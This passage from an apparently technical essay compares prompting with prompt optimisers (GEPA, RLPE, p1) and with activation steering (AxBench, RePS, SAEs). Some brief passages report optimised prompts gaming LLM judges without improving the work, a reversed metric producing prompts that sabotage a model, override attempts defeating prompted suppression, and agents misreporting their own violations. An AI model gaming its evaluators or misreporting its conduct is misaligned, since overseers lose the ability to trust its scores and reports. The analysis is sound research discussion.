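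Anthropic's prompt for its Claude chat service partly supports this pattern. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists several changes that fit it. Anthropic deleted a patch that told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", presumably because the new model no longer overused them. It added rules of conduct, such as not giving exact diet or exercise targets to someone who shows signs of an eating disorder.

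But Anthropic also added new instructions on method, which goes against the pattern. Claude must now search for a suitable tool before it says that it can't do something, and it should try to find missing information with its tools before it asks the user. As models gain new abilities, developers apparently write new instructions on how to use those abilities. These instructions may later become unnecessary too, but the total number need not fall.

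A newer model can also make facts in a prompt unnecessary. The older prompt stated that Donald Trump was president, because Opus 4.6 might otherwise deny it. Anthropic removed this line for Opus 4.7, which had learned from more recent text. Training can teach a model public facts like this one, but is unlikely to teach it what "DC" means in one particular hospital's letters.

Some method instructions remain in a milder form. Claude Code's prompt used to include an instruction to always verify changes to what users see on the screen. According to Wu, the team replaced this with an explanation that tests of the underlying program often miss problems with the user's experience, and a request to run the app after larger changes. She was still dissatisfied because the new wording didn't define a large change. In general, she advises softening an instruction until it is true every time the model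 reads it. In the formula, this raises p to 1, so even an instruction on method would do no harm.

Some lines are also hard to classify. "Default to writing no comments" looks like a preference about the finished code, but Shihipar describes it as protection against a weakness of older models. Anthropic's request for shorter answers, added for Opus 4.7, could be a lasting preference or a patch for that model's wordiness. To settle such cases, a developer would have to remove one line at a time and compare the results on several models. Anthropic has reported only the combined effect of its deletions.

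### Twenty-six ways to ask for better tests

In *agentic testing* (2026), Dan Luu came closer to testing single instructions. He had agents write a program for Zstd, a data compression format, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The prompt had 26 versions. One gave no advice on testing, and most of the others named a technique or a piece of software to use. He also tried four skills with longer instructions. He ran each version 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a very high setting, and counted how many of the resulting programs passed every test in a hidden set.

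No instruction did much better than the rest, and the version without advice scored well above average. "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, did about as well as no advice. One popular skill added more than 20,000 tokens of instructions and raised the cost by 26% at medium effort and 41% at the higher setting. It did not make the programs more reliable.

Test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests before the code, did worse than average. Luu had predicted this, though with only 55% confidence, and he saw the same result in a second task. Willison (2026) had recommended the technique in February as a "pleasingly succinct way to get better results out of a coding agent". Agents told to use it wrote twice as many tests, but many of the tests missed the difficult cases.

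Luu read the agents' work and found that they usually applied techniques superficially. Agents he told to use software for mathematical proofs mostly proved things that had never been in doubt, then relied on ordinary tests. Naming a technique evidently wasn't enough to make the agents use it well. If developers trained a future model to test software properly, the same short instruction might start to help. Step-by-step prompting followed a similar course. In 2022 it did little for small models but helped large ones a great deal, and it became nearly redundant once models learned to reason unprompted.

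A skill that Luu wrote himself in about two minutes scored highest. It consisted of five instructions on method, which is evidence against the idea that such instructions no longer help strong models. Luu told the agent to identify where subtle bugs were likely, to choose test inputs on which a plausible mistake would change the result, and to avoid random inputs that all fail in the same way. His skill addressed faults he had seen in agents' work, while the others read like tutorials.

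The top score may be partly luck, as the highest of many scores often is. If all 30 versions had a true success rate of 50%, the best score would still average about 58% with 160 runs each. Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking, and notes that the agents almost never followed his instruction to recheck their work with a fresh context.

Zmiev (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from Luu's results than Luu does. In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, he argues that each new model makes existing workflows useless, and cites Luu's finding that agents did well without advice. He doesn't mention that Luu's own skill did best. Luu also tested only one model, so he can't show that the other instructions used to work and then stopped working. They may never have helped. Zmiev makes exceptions for small models that people run on their own computers and for finding out what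 a user requires, which he considers the only part of writing detailed specifications that is still useful.

Luu reports that, in his own work, moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 broke some prompting habits that had been fairly reliable, although the newer model seemed more capable overall. His successful skill may not last either, because several of its instructions correct mistakes that current agents tend to make.

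## Can computation write the prompt instead?

Luu based his successful skill on faults he had seen in agents' work. A program can do something similar by testing a prompt, examining the failures and rewriting the prompt. Prompts written this way often do much better than a bare request, but the improvement usually levels off after a few hundred or a few thousand rollouts. People still have to supply the tasks and the metric, and usually more.

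### Prompt writing as search

A prompt optimiser needs some tasks, a metric μ that scores each answer, and a budget of B rollouts. If y_p(x) is the model's answer to task x with prompt p, the optimiser looks for the prompt that maximises

E[μ(y_p(x))], using at most B rollouts.

E is the average over all the tasks the prompt might face, which the optimiser can only estimate. It tries candidate prompts on training tasks, compares the promising ones on a separate selection set, and returns the one with the best score. Luck inflates that score, just as it does when people choose the prompt, so a fair test needs a third set of tasks.

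Early optimisers learned from scores alone. One of them, APE, introduced by Zhou and colleagues in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), has a language model write many instructions and keeps those that score highest, according to Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) in *RLPE*. DSPy relied more on worked examples, which it collects from the model's own successful attempts. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DSPy's optimised prompt is in effect a set of these examples. MIPROv2, a later optimiser in DSPy, searches over instructions and examples together. On its heaviest setting it proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, and uses the scores so far to decide which combination to test next.

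### How GEPA works

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) also uses information about why an attempt failed. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a simple prompt and score it on every task in the selection set. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It finds the prompts with the highest score on each selection task. It drops any prompt that another one matches on every task and beats on at least one. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that are best on more tasks.
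2. It runs this prompt on a small batch of training tasks (three in the experiments).
3. It gives a language model the prompt, the traces (full records of the runs), the scores, and written feedback such as error messages.
4. The language model rewrites the prompt. If the system uses different prompts for different steps, it rewrites only one of them.
5. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it if the score doesn't rise.
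6. If the score does rise, GEPA tests the new prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

Suppose the hospital uses GEPA to write its letter-sorting prompt, with a selection set of only six letters. The scores are invented.

| Prompt | Letters sorted correctly | Selection score |
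|---|---|---|
| A. Assign each letter to a department. | 1, 2, 3 | 50% |
| B. A, plus: "DC" means the day clinic. | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 67% |
| C. B, plus: unless the letter is from the District Council. | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 83% |

In the first round, A is the only prompt available. It sorts one of three training letters correctly, and the feedback shows that the other two should have gone to the day clinic. The language model adds the meaning of "DC" to A, producing B. B gets two of the three letters right, so GEPA tests it on the selection set. There B correctly sorts letters 4 and 5, which A got wrong, but it missorts letter 3, which A got right. Letter 3 came from the District Council.

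At the start of the second round, A has the best score on four letters and B on five, counting letter 6 as a tie because both get it wrong. GEPA therefore picks B with a probability of 5/9. Suppose it does, and B wrongly sends a council letter, one of the three new training letters, to the day clinic. The language model adds the exception to B, which produces C. C sorts all three training letters correctly, and then five of the six selection letters. It now matches or beats A and B on every selection letter, so GEPA drops both.

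This small search takes 30 rollouts, 18 of them on the selection set. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA generally uses most of its rollouts on selection. With 300 selection tasks, as on HotpotQA, IFBench and HoVer, each prompt that passes the batch test takes 306 rollouts, so a budget of about 6,900 rollouts allows at most 21 such prompts.

GEPA keeps several prompts because a less successful one may contain something useful. On four benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 percentage points over the starting prompts. The gain was 6.1 points when the program always rewrote the best prompt so far, and 5.1 when it kept the top four.

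### Against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt a task several times, then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. Training ran for 500 steps. In most of the experiments, the model made 12 attempts at each of four tasks per step, or 24,000 attempts in total.

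The table gives test scores in percent. No GRPO results exist for GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights are not public.

| Task | Qwen3 8B, plain | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GEPA's rollouts with Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini, plain | GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (answer questions using several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer (find the documents needed to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
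| PUPA (get help from an outside model without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| IFBench (follow precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 | 53.0 | 65.2 |

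On average, GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percentage points. The paper also claims a lead of up to 20%. GEPA's largest lead in the table is 19 points, and a variant that merges prompts from different branches of the search led by 21. GRPO won on AIME, but its lead there was 9 more correct attempts out of 150.

The claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But the full search used 3,593, and nobody could have known at 678 that nothing better would turn up. If we count whole budgets, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. IFBench is also the task on which GRPO did worse than no training. The counts leave out calls to the model that rewrites the prompts. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) describes this omission as GEPA's usual accounting.

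GRPO may also have had too few rollouts to do well. Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers have used up to hundreds of thousands. They tried several settings by hand and used a validation set to decide when to stop. To save money, they mostly used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. When they trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer, GEPA's lead was similar. LoRA therefore probably doesn't explain the lead on that task, but the small number of rollouts might. Khatri and colleagues found that a training method can be behind at a small budget and ahead at a larger one.

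The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents that the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. Those two tasks account for nearly all of GEPA's advantage, and its average lead on the other four is less than 1 point. The results may therefore reflect the value of written feedback as much as the choice between changing the prompt and changing the weights.

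*P^2O* (2026) combines GEPA's prompt search with GRPO training, so researchers don't have to choose between the two. GEPA isn't always the best prompt optimiser. In *PrefPO* (2026), the three researchers who later developed RLPE tested prompt optimisers, including their own, on nine tasks. Theirs did best on four, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two.

### Training a model to write prompts

GEPA depends on how well an existing model can rewrite prompts. In RLPE (Reinforcement Learned Prompt Engineering), Singhal and colleagues trained a model to do this. Their "advisor", a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, receives ten questions, the answers that the model gpt-oss-20b gave, and whether each was correct. It then writes one prompt for the whole benchmark. The advisor's reward is gpt-oss-20b's accuracy when it answers the same ten questions again with this prompt.

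The researchers trained a separate advisor on each of three benchmarks. Each run produced 12,800 prompts, so gpt-oss-20b had to give at least about 128,000 answers. On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, the advisor's prompts raised accuracy from 35% to 52%, compared with 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts and 41% for Claude Opus 5's. The advisor also beat both models, and GEPA, on a set of difficult reasoning problems. On a block-stacking benchmark, it scored 47%, behind GEPA with 51% and Claude Opus 5 with 58%.

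Some of these gains may come from making gpt-oss-20b think longer. The researchers ran it at low reasoning effort and chose benchmarks on which more effort helped a lot. One of the advisor's prompts tells the model never to guess and to trace every step. A user could perhaps get a similar effect by raising the effort setting, and a test at high effort would show how much of the gain remains.

The advisors were less successful on a new benchmark, JustLogic. Their prompts scored between 53% and 54%, compared with 48% for the plain prompt and 66% for GEPA's. GEPA could test its candidates on JustLogic before choosing one, whereas the advisors had to write a prompt after seeing ten answers. So even a trained prompt writer could probably benefit from search.

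Singhal and colleagues also had the Enigmata advisor write new prompts for other models, based on those models' own answers. Scores rose by an average of 12.3 points for gpt-oss-120b, which is in the same family as the model used in training, but by only 1.2 points for GPT-5 nano. They fell by 1.7 to 3.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4. The advisor may have learned what works for the gpt-oss family more than how to prompt models in general.

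### Why more tasks can make the search harder

An optimiser can only improve a prompt if it can tell good candidates from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, found that this is much easier on some tasks than on others. They also trained a model to write prompts, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights for both the writing and the answering. Training on 64 instruction-following questions raised accuracy on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.5%. Training on 30 AIME problems from 2024 raised accuracy on the 2025 problems only from 47.0% to 47.2%. GEPA also helped on IFBench but not on AIME.

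To explain this, Gao and colleagues split the variation between prompts' measured scores into two parts. Suppose an optimiser tests N prompts on one question, with M answers for each, and prompt n gives the right answer with probability p_n. If p̄ is the average of these probabilities, the expected variance of the measured scores is

[(N − 1)/N²] Σ p_n(1 − p_n)/M + (1/N) Σ (p_n − p̄)².

The first term comes from luck in the individual answers and shrinks as M grows. The second comes from real differences between the prompts, which the optimiser is meant to detect.

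In an invented example with two prompts, the first prompt answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the second 40%, so the second term is 0.04. With one answer per prompt, the first term is 0.10, which hides the difference. With ten answers it falls to 0.01, so extra computation helps. If we add another question on which the percentages are reversed, both prompts average 60% and the second term is zero. More computation can't find a better prompt then, because neither is better over the two questions.

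Gao and colleagues' method, p1, therefore selects the few questions on which prompts' results differ most. Training on only two AIME problems from 2024 raised accuracy on the 2025 problems to 54.0% with one pair and 50.1% with another. Training on a single problem led to overfitting. For IFBench, where a good prompt tends to help with most questions, training on the full set of 64 worked best. The gains were much smaller for a model with 1.7 billion weights, whose accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems rose from 35.6% to at most 37.0%.

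The most successful prompt told the model to write down every idea, dead end and intermediate calculation. This advice is general, though following it probably also uses more computation per question. GEPA's prompt contained details that seem to come from a particular geometry problem in the training set. GEPA's standard instructions encourage this by telling the rewriting model to include "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task". That would be a good way to record what "DC" means at the hospital, but in competition mathematics it may only preserve facts about old problems.

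### When optimised prompts fail

Rewording a prompt can't help much if the model already does nearly as well as any wording would allow. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two recent reasoning models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from giving complete answers in a form the scoring program could read, not from better mathematics.

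GEPA helped neither model on HotpotQA. With Qwen, it kept the one-line prompt it had started from. Agrawal and colleagues gained 20 and 31 points on the same dataset, but with a different task. Their system had to search for the right documents, and the optimised prompt included instructions for writing a good second query. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models ten paragraphs that already contained the answer, which left less to explain in a prompt.

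They had also run a pilot that started from a prompt people had tuned by hand, and neither GEPA nor SkillOpt, another optimiser, could improve on it. For the main experiments they chose a minimal starting prompt instead, which left the optimisers more room to improve it. An optimiser's gain over a minimal prompt therefore doesn't show that the optimiser would beat a careful human writer.

Yang and Li tested four kinds of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash, a strong reasoning model, and found no significant gain from any of them. They distinguish problems a prompt can fix, such as a wrong format, from those it can't, such as missing knowledge or a cut-off answer. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, every optimiser failed. On 190 difficult science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without finding a prompt worth keeping. Most of their other tests used only 20 examples and a very short search, so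 they were too small to rule out useful gains.

Optimisers can also raise a score without improving the work. In one of Yang and Li's tests, GEPA raised GPT-6's score on a financial task from 70.4% to 89.1%. GEPA had partly reconstructed the judge's scoring rules from the feedback, and the new prompt included a warning that violations score zero. Yang and Li attribute about 3.5 points of the gain to this and 10.5 to better instructions. These add up to 14 points, but the score rose by almost 19, so the split is uncertain.

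*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) provides a clearer case. A revised prompt used the vocabulary that a judge preferred, and the share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change. Wahi points out that training weights or selecting among many answers can exploit a faulty metric too. People can at least read a prompt, although they can't always tell from its wording what it will do.

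An optimiser can also find prompts that make a model perform much worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the metric so that GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the usual instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

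A score can also rise on the selection set but fall on new tasks. With SkillOpt, Qwen's score on the HotpotQA selection set rose from 62.0% to 77.6%, but its test score fell by 3.2 points.

The evidence on moving an optimised prompt to another model is mixed. When Agrawal and colleagues used the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini, the average score rose by 9.0 points, almost as much as the 9.6-point gain on Qwen itself. Running GEPA again on GPT-4.1 Mini produced a gain of 12.2 points. Moving a prompt to another task is riskier. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that an optimised prompt's advantage on one benchmark often fails to carry over to another, whichever model runs it.

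### Does the score keep rising?

In most of these experiments, the score levels off early. On IFBench, GEPA found no better prompt in the last 81% of its budget. In *ROMA* (2026), GEPA needed 560 scored attempts to converge, while a modified version needed 150 and reached higher scores on three benchmarks. A better search algorithm can therefore raise scores more than a larger budget can. When Singhal and colleagues had models repeatedly revise their own prompts, nearly all gained less than 3 points.

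GEPA gained more from a larger search budget when it searched on the tasks it had to solve. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write 35 programs for graphics processors. In results they describe as preliminary, the share of programs that ran faster than the standard version rose from almost zero to more than 20% as the search budget grew. GEPA could test each program directly and didn't need to find advice that would also work for other programs. This resembles a chess program that spends its computation on the current position.

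A prompt also has a ceiling, because it can only bring out abilities the model already has. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so its ceiling may be higher. GRPO's win on AIME fits this but is too small to establish it. To find out, researchers would have to run both methods on the same tasks until neither improved further.

### What people still supply

Optimisers reduce the work of finding the right wording, but people still make many of the decisions around it.

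| Human input | What people supplied in GEPA's experiments | How far a program can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Rules for scoring, such as the balance between a good answer and privacy | It can't decide what people should value |
| Tasks | From 90 to 450 tasks for training and selection, with correct answers or other means of scoring | It can generate some kinds, such as puzzles |
| Feedback | Code that reports, for example, which documents are missing | Sometimes an error message already provides it |
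| Starting prompt | Often one plain sentence naming the inputs and outputs | It needs very little to start from |
| Instructions to the optimiser | A general request to study the failures and record useful facts and strategies | RLPE learns some of this skill, but people wrote its instructions too |
| Structure of the system | The order of steps, such as searching, summarising and searching again | GEPA leaves this unchanged |

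Some of these inputs contain the kind of knowledge that Sutton would prefer a system to discover. The feedback for HotpotQA shows which step failed to find a document, and the division into steps is a human idea about how to answer such questions. RLPE's developers also removed training questions where the choice of prompt made no difference, cutting some datasets by up to half.

Still, prompt optimisation uses both of Sutton's general methods. GEPA searches through possible prompts, and RLPE learns to write them. Both can discover instructions for how to do a task and patches for a model's faults, so nobody has to write these by hand. People still supply the goals and local facts, through the metric and the labelled tasks. More computation helps an optimiser while its score is still rising, but the score often levels off early. Once the search ends, the prompt is as fixed as a hand-written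 one.

However, when the hospital reruns the optimiser for a new model, that model can also rewrite the prompt, so a stronger model may improve the search for a better prompt as well as the answers.

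## What does it show when a prompt beats a more elaborate alignment method?

Even an unoptimised prompt can beat methods that took far more work to develop. Such a win shows that the elaborate method is unnecessary for one behaviour in one model, under the conditions of the test. It doesn't show that prompting will still win when researchers put more compute into the rival method, or that the model will follow the prompt when a user tries to make it do otherwise. The best-documented case is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared prompting with several kinds of steering, which means changing a model's internal activations to change its behaviour.

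### How steering works

As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations. In the simplest kind of steering, researchers add a fixed vector to them:

h ← h + αv.

Here h is the activations of one token at one layer, v is a direction associated with some concept, such as baseball, and α sets the strength. An α that is too small has no noticeable effect, while one that is too large may make the model write only about baseball or stop making sense.

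The difference-in-means method finds v by averaging the activations over texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average over texts that don't. Other methods train v on examples until the steered model is likely to write responses that contain the concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without any list of concepts. It is a small network that turns the activations x into a much longer list of features z, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

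z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc),  x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

The network learns the matrices W and the vectors b, and σ sets small values to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where the first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, ‖z‖₀ counts the active features, and λ sets how heavily that count weighs. The SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, studied have about 131,000 features, of which only around ten are active at a time. The hope is that each feature will match one recognisable concept, which somebody, usually another language model, then has to name. To steer with an SAE, researchers hold one feature at a chosen value and let the rest of the model continue from the altered activations.

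### The AxBench results

Wu and colleagues ran two tests on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In concept detection, a method had to detect whether a text contained a given concept. In steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an ordinary instruction, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge while answering a programming question.

They examined two layers of each model, using 500 concepts per layer and 144 example responses per concept. Half of the responses for each concept contained it. The concepts came from names a language model had given to SAE features, such as "terms related to apple trees", which should have favoured the SAEs if the names were right.

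A language model judged each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent answer that follows the instruction but brings in the concept awkwardly might get c = 1 and i = f = 2, for a score of 1.5. An answer that discusses the bridge and ignores the question gets 0, so blunt steering does badly.

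In detection, difference-in-means did best and SAEs were not competitive. In steering, prompting came first and fine-tuning second. These are some of the steering scores:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
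| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting scored about 40% higher than LoReFT on the 9B model, but the two practically tied on the 2B model. (A prompt isn't applied at a particular layer, so its scores differ between layers only because the concepts do.) Although prompting won, it averaged only 0.9 out of 2, so it beat the other methods without doing the job well.

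Difference-in-means was the best method for detecting concepts but a poor one for steering, so a direction that detects a concept in a text evidently doesn't always make a model write about it.

### Who wrote the prompts

The winning prompts were only partly hand-written. According to Wu and colleagues, people wrote a template, and the language model GPT-4o-mini used it to produce a prompt for each concept. Each prompt was an instruction to work a concept such as baseball into every answer, followed by the user's request. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the average length as 93 tokens.

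The baseline was therefore partly automated, but it involved no search, since no program tested several prompts for a concept and kept the best. It also contained little of the hand-crafted knowledge that Sutton criticises, because each prompt stated a goal and the model's training supplied nearly everything else.

The prompts benefited from a second language model's skill at writing instructions. The trained methods had similar help and also relied on prompting, because a prompted GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses they learned from.

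The tuning was uneven, but it didn't consistently favor either method. Wu and colleagues left the prompts untuned and tuned the steering methods on detection, which is a doubtful guide to steering, as difference-in-means shows. But they also chose a separate strength α for each steering vector by trying a range of strengths on five instructions, keeping the best, and reporting its score on five others. They made no such selection for the prompts. Bao and colleagues say that choosing strengths this way takes hundreds of sampled responses per vector.

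### Later attempts to close the gap

Four months after AxBench, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced RePS, a better way to train steering, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. RePS uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains the model to prefer the answer with the concept when steering is on, and the answer without it when steering is reversed. To compare combinations of method and training objective fairly, they tried 72 settings for each combination on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on two larger Gemma-3 models.

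| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, older training | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

On the 2B model, LoRA trained with RePS beat the prompt at both layers. On the three larger models, prompting beat every other method, and at 27B the next-best method scored 18% lower than prompting. The scores for 12B and 27B are not comparable with the others, because the researchers tested those two models on a different set of 100 concepts and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128. We therefore can't tell from the table whether steering improves with model size.

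Part of the improvement came from tuning. At layer 20 of the 9B model, AxBench's trained vector scored 0.630. A similar vector with the older training objective scored 0.788 after the search for good settings and with its strength varied randomly during training. RePS, the new objective, raised this to 0.892. About 60% of the gain therefore came before RePS, although the first two vectors don't use quite the same method. The gap to prompting at that layer shrank from 0.445 to 0.183.

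Wu and colleagues also tested suppression, where the model should avoid a concept. With ordinary requests, prompting again did best, scoring 1.258 on the 27B model against 1.031 for steering. When users tried to override the instruction, however, prompting was less effective than steering, and the override attempts worked better on larger models.

Two studies from May 2026 suggest that ordinary steering loses partly because it pushes equally hard everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how much a prompt changes the activations at each token, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. They replaced the constant strength with one calculated from the token's own activations:

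h ← h + α · ReLU(h·w + b) · v,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. They then trained w, b and v to reproduce the prompt's effect on the model. This steering compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of personas, two of the three benchmarks they used. Bao and colleagues took a different route and added the vector only at a few tokens of the user's prompt, leaving the generated text alone. On AxBench this beat vectors that act on the whole text.

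Heyman and Vandeputte's result comes closest to overturning AxBench's, but their method needs a working prompt to imitate, as context distillation does. The prompt is therefore a source of training data as well as a baseline. They can also discard the responses in which the prompt failed, so the method learns only from the prompt's successes, and they think this may be how it can surpass the prompt.

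Jørgensen and Hansen set out to defend SAEs. They suspected that many features in AxBench had the wrong labels, so they chose new labels using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums. They checked how well each feature's activity predicted the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. With these labels, steering Gemma-2-9B through an SAE scored close to LoRA, the fine-tuning method in AxBench, and matched it on several forums.

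SAEs still lost to prompting, even though the paper's subtitle says they *can* outperform simple baselines. Prompting also improved with the plainer labels. But the gap mostly closed when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared. Much of the gap must therefore have come from the steered model writing worse or ignoring the instruction, which fits their description of steering as "controlled damage" to a model. They had also selected features that were likely to steer well. Their result shows that some SAE features work, but a user who wants a particular concept may not find a suitable feature.

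Prompting also carries over to new concepts and models, an advantage these scores don't measure. *HyperSteer* (2025) tests a network that generates steering for new concepts on 500 concepts absent from its training. Prompting was the only AxBench baseline that could be included, because the others need training or examples for each concept. A prompt can also be used unchanged on a different model, whereas a steering vector is specific to one model's activations.

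### Why a prompt looks cheap

Suppose that a team wants to produce K different behaviours, with N answers for each. The cost per behaviour is

F/K + t + Nr,

where F is the one-off cost of making the method work at all, t is the cost of setting it up for one behaviour, and r is the extra cost of each answer.

For prompting, F is enormous, but the model's developer has already spent it. Every method in the comparison benefits from pre-training, whereas assistant training specifically teaches a model to respond to written requests. Without assistant training, prompts are much less effective, which is why Askell and colleagues needed example conversations just to get base models to behave like assistants. Jørgensen and Hansen say that the prompting baseline "can seem unfair" for this reason.

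Whether the comparison is unfair depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a method today can ignore money that others have already spent, but that spending matters when deciding whether steering deserves more research, because companies have spent years training models to follow prompts and put hardly any effort into training them to respond well to steering. Some of the work behind the SAEs was also already done, since Google had trained and published them.

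The setup cost t includes human work that is easy to miss. Whoever wrote AxBench's template may have tried one version or thirty, and readers couldn't tell which from the scores. Many papers leave such attempts out, as the earlier discussion of record-keeping showed. The setup work for steering is easier to see. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, so each feature required 400 answers, compared with 20 for each prompt.

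Steering has a clear advantage only in r, the resources needed to run it, and the saving is small. In *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of both AxBench and the RePS paper, estimates that for a typical model with 7 billion weights and a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token prompt takes about 2.5% extra memory and a steering vector about 0.02%. Wu therefore criticises papers that promote steering for its low resource use without measuring the difference, and advises researchers to start with a prompting baseline.

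### What follows from a win

The AxBench results support using a prompt rather than going to the trouble of an SAE when a developer wants a model like Gemma-2-9B to mention a topic and the users don't mind. The later work strengthens this conclusion in one respect, because prompting still beat RePS on the 9B and larger models even though the rival methods had received dozens of tuning runs and the prompts none.

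The AxBench result tells us little about behaviours that matter more for alignment. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench's concepts are often very fine-grained, and that its test instructions were sampled rather than designed around particular concepts. Mentioning apple trees in an answer is very different from being honest under pressure, because the model has no reason to resist a request to mention them and a judge can see at once whether it complied.

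The ranking can change under harder conditions. Anthropic's prompt of 14 conversations reduced toxic text but made no clear difference against live attackers, whereas rejection sampling did. A team that ran only the toxicity test might have concluded that the prompt was enough.

An instruction is especially weak evidence of safety when the worry is that the model may not follow it. Telling a model to report its mistakes works only if it complies, and some of the agents described earlier misreported their own violations. Steering and detection don't depend on the model following instructions in the same way, because they act on or read its activations directly. They can fail for other reasons, and AxBench gives good reason to doubt SAEs in particular. But prompting doesn't become a substitute for a detector because it did better at getting a model to mention things.

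Both methods relied on learning, so the result also doesn't show that hand-crafted knowledge beats it. An SAE learns its features from a model's activations, while the prompts relied on everything Gemma had learned in training, which took far more computation than training the SAE. Steering might catch up if researchers used more compute on it, but testing that would require measuring how its score changes as compute increases, not just a single comparison.

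### Must a new method beat a prompt first?

Many researchers, including Wu, think that a more elaborate alignment method should at least be compared with a prompt. This comparison exposes complexity that serves no purpose. If papers on steering compared their methods only with one another, they could report steady progress while every method did worse than a one-sentence request. AxBench showed that SAEs did worse than prompting, after a period of great enthusiasm for them. The comparison also takes little effort, since almost anyone can write a prompt and run it.

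Its danger is that it judges a method by how well it performs on the day of the test. In the hospital example, a strict reviewer would have rejected the optimiser at 100 minutes of compute, although it was well ahead at 1,000. A reviewer could easily have rejected trained steering vectors similarly, since they looked hopeless on the 9B model in January 2025 but recovered more than half of the gap at one layer by May. Sutton's history also includes methods that did worse than hand-crafted ones until enough computation was available.

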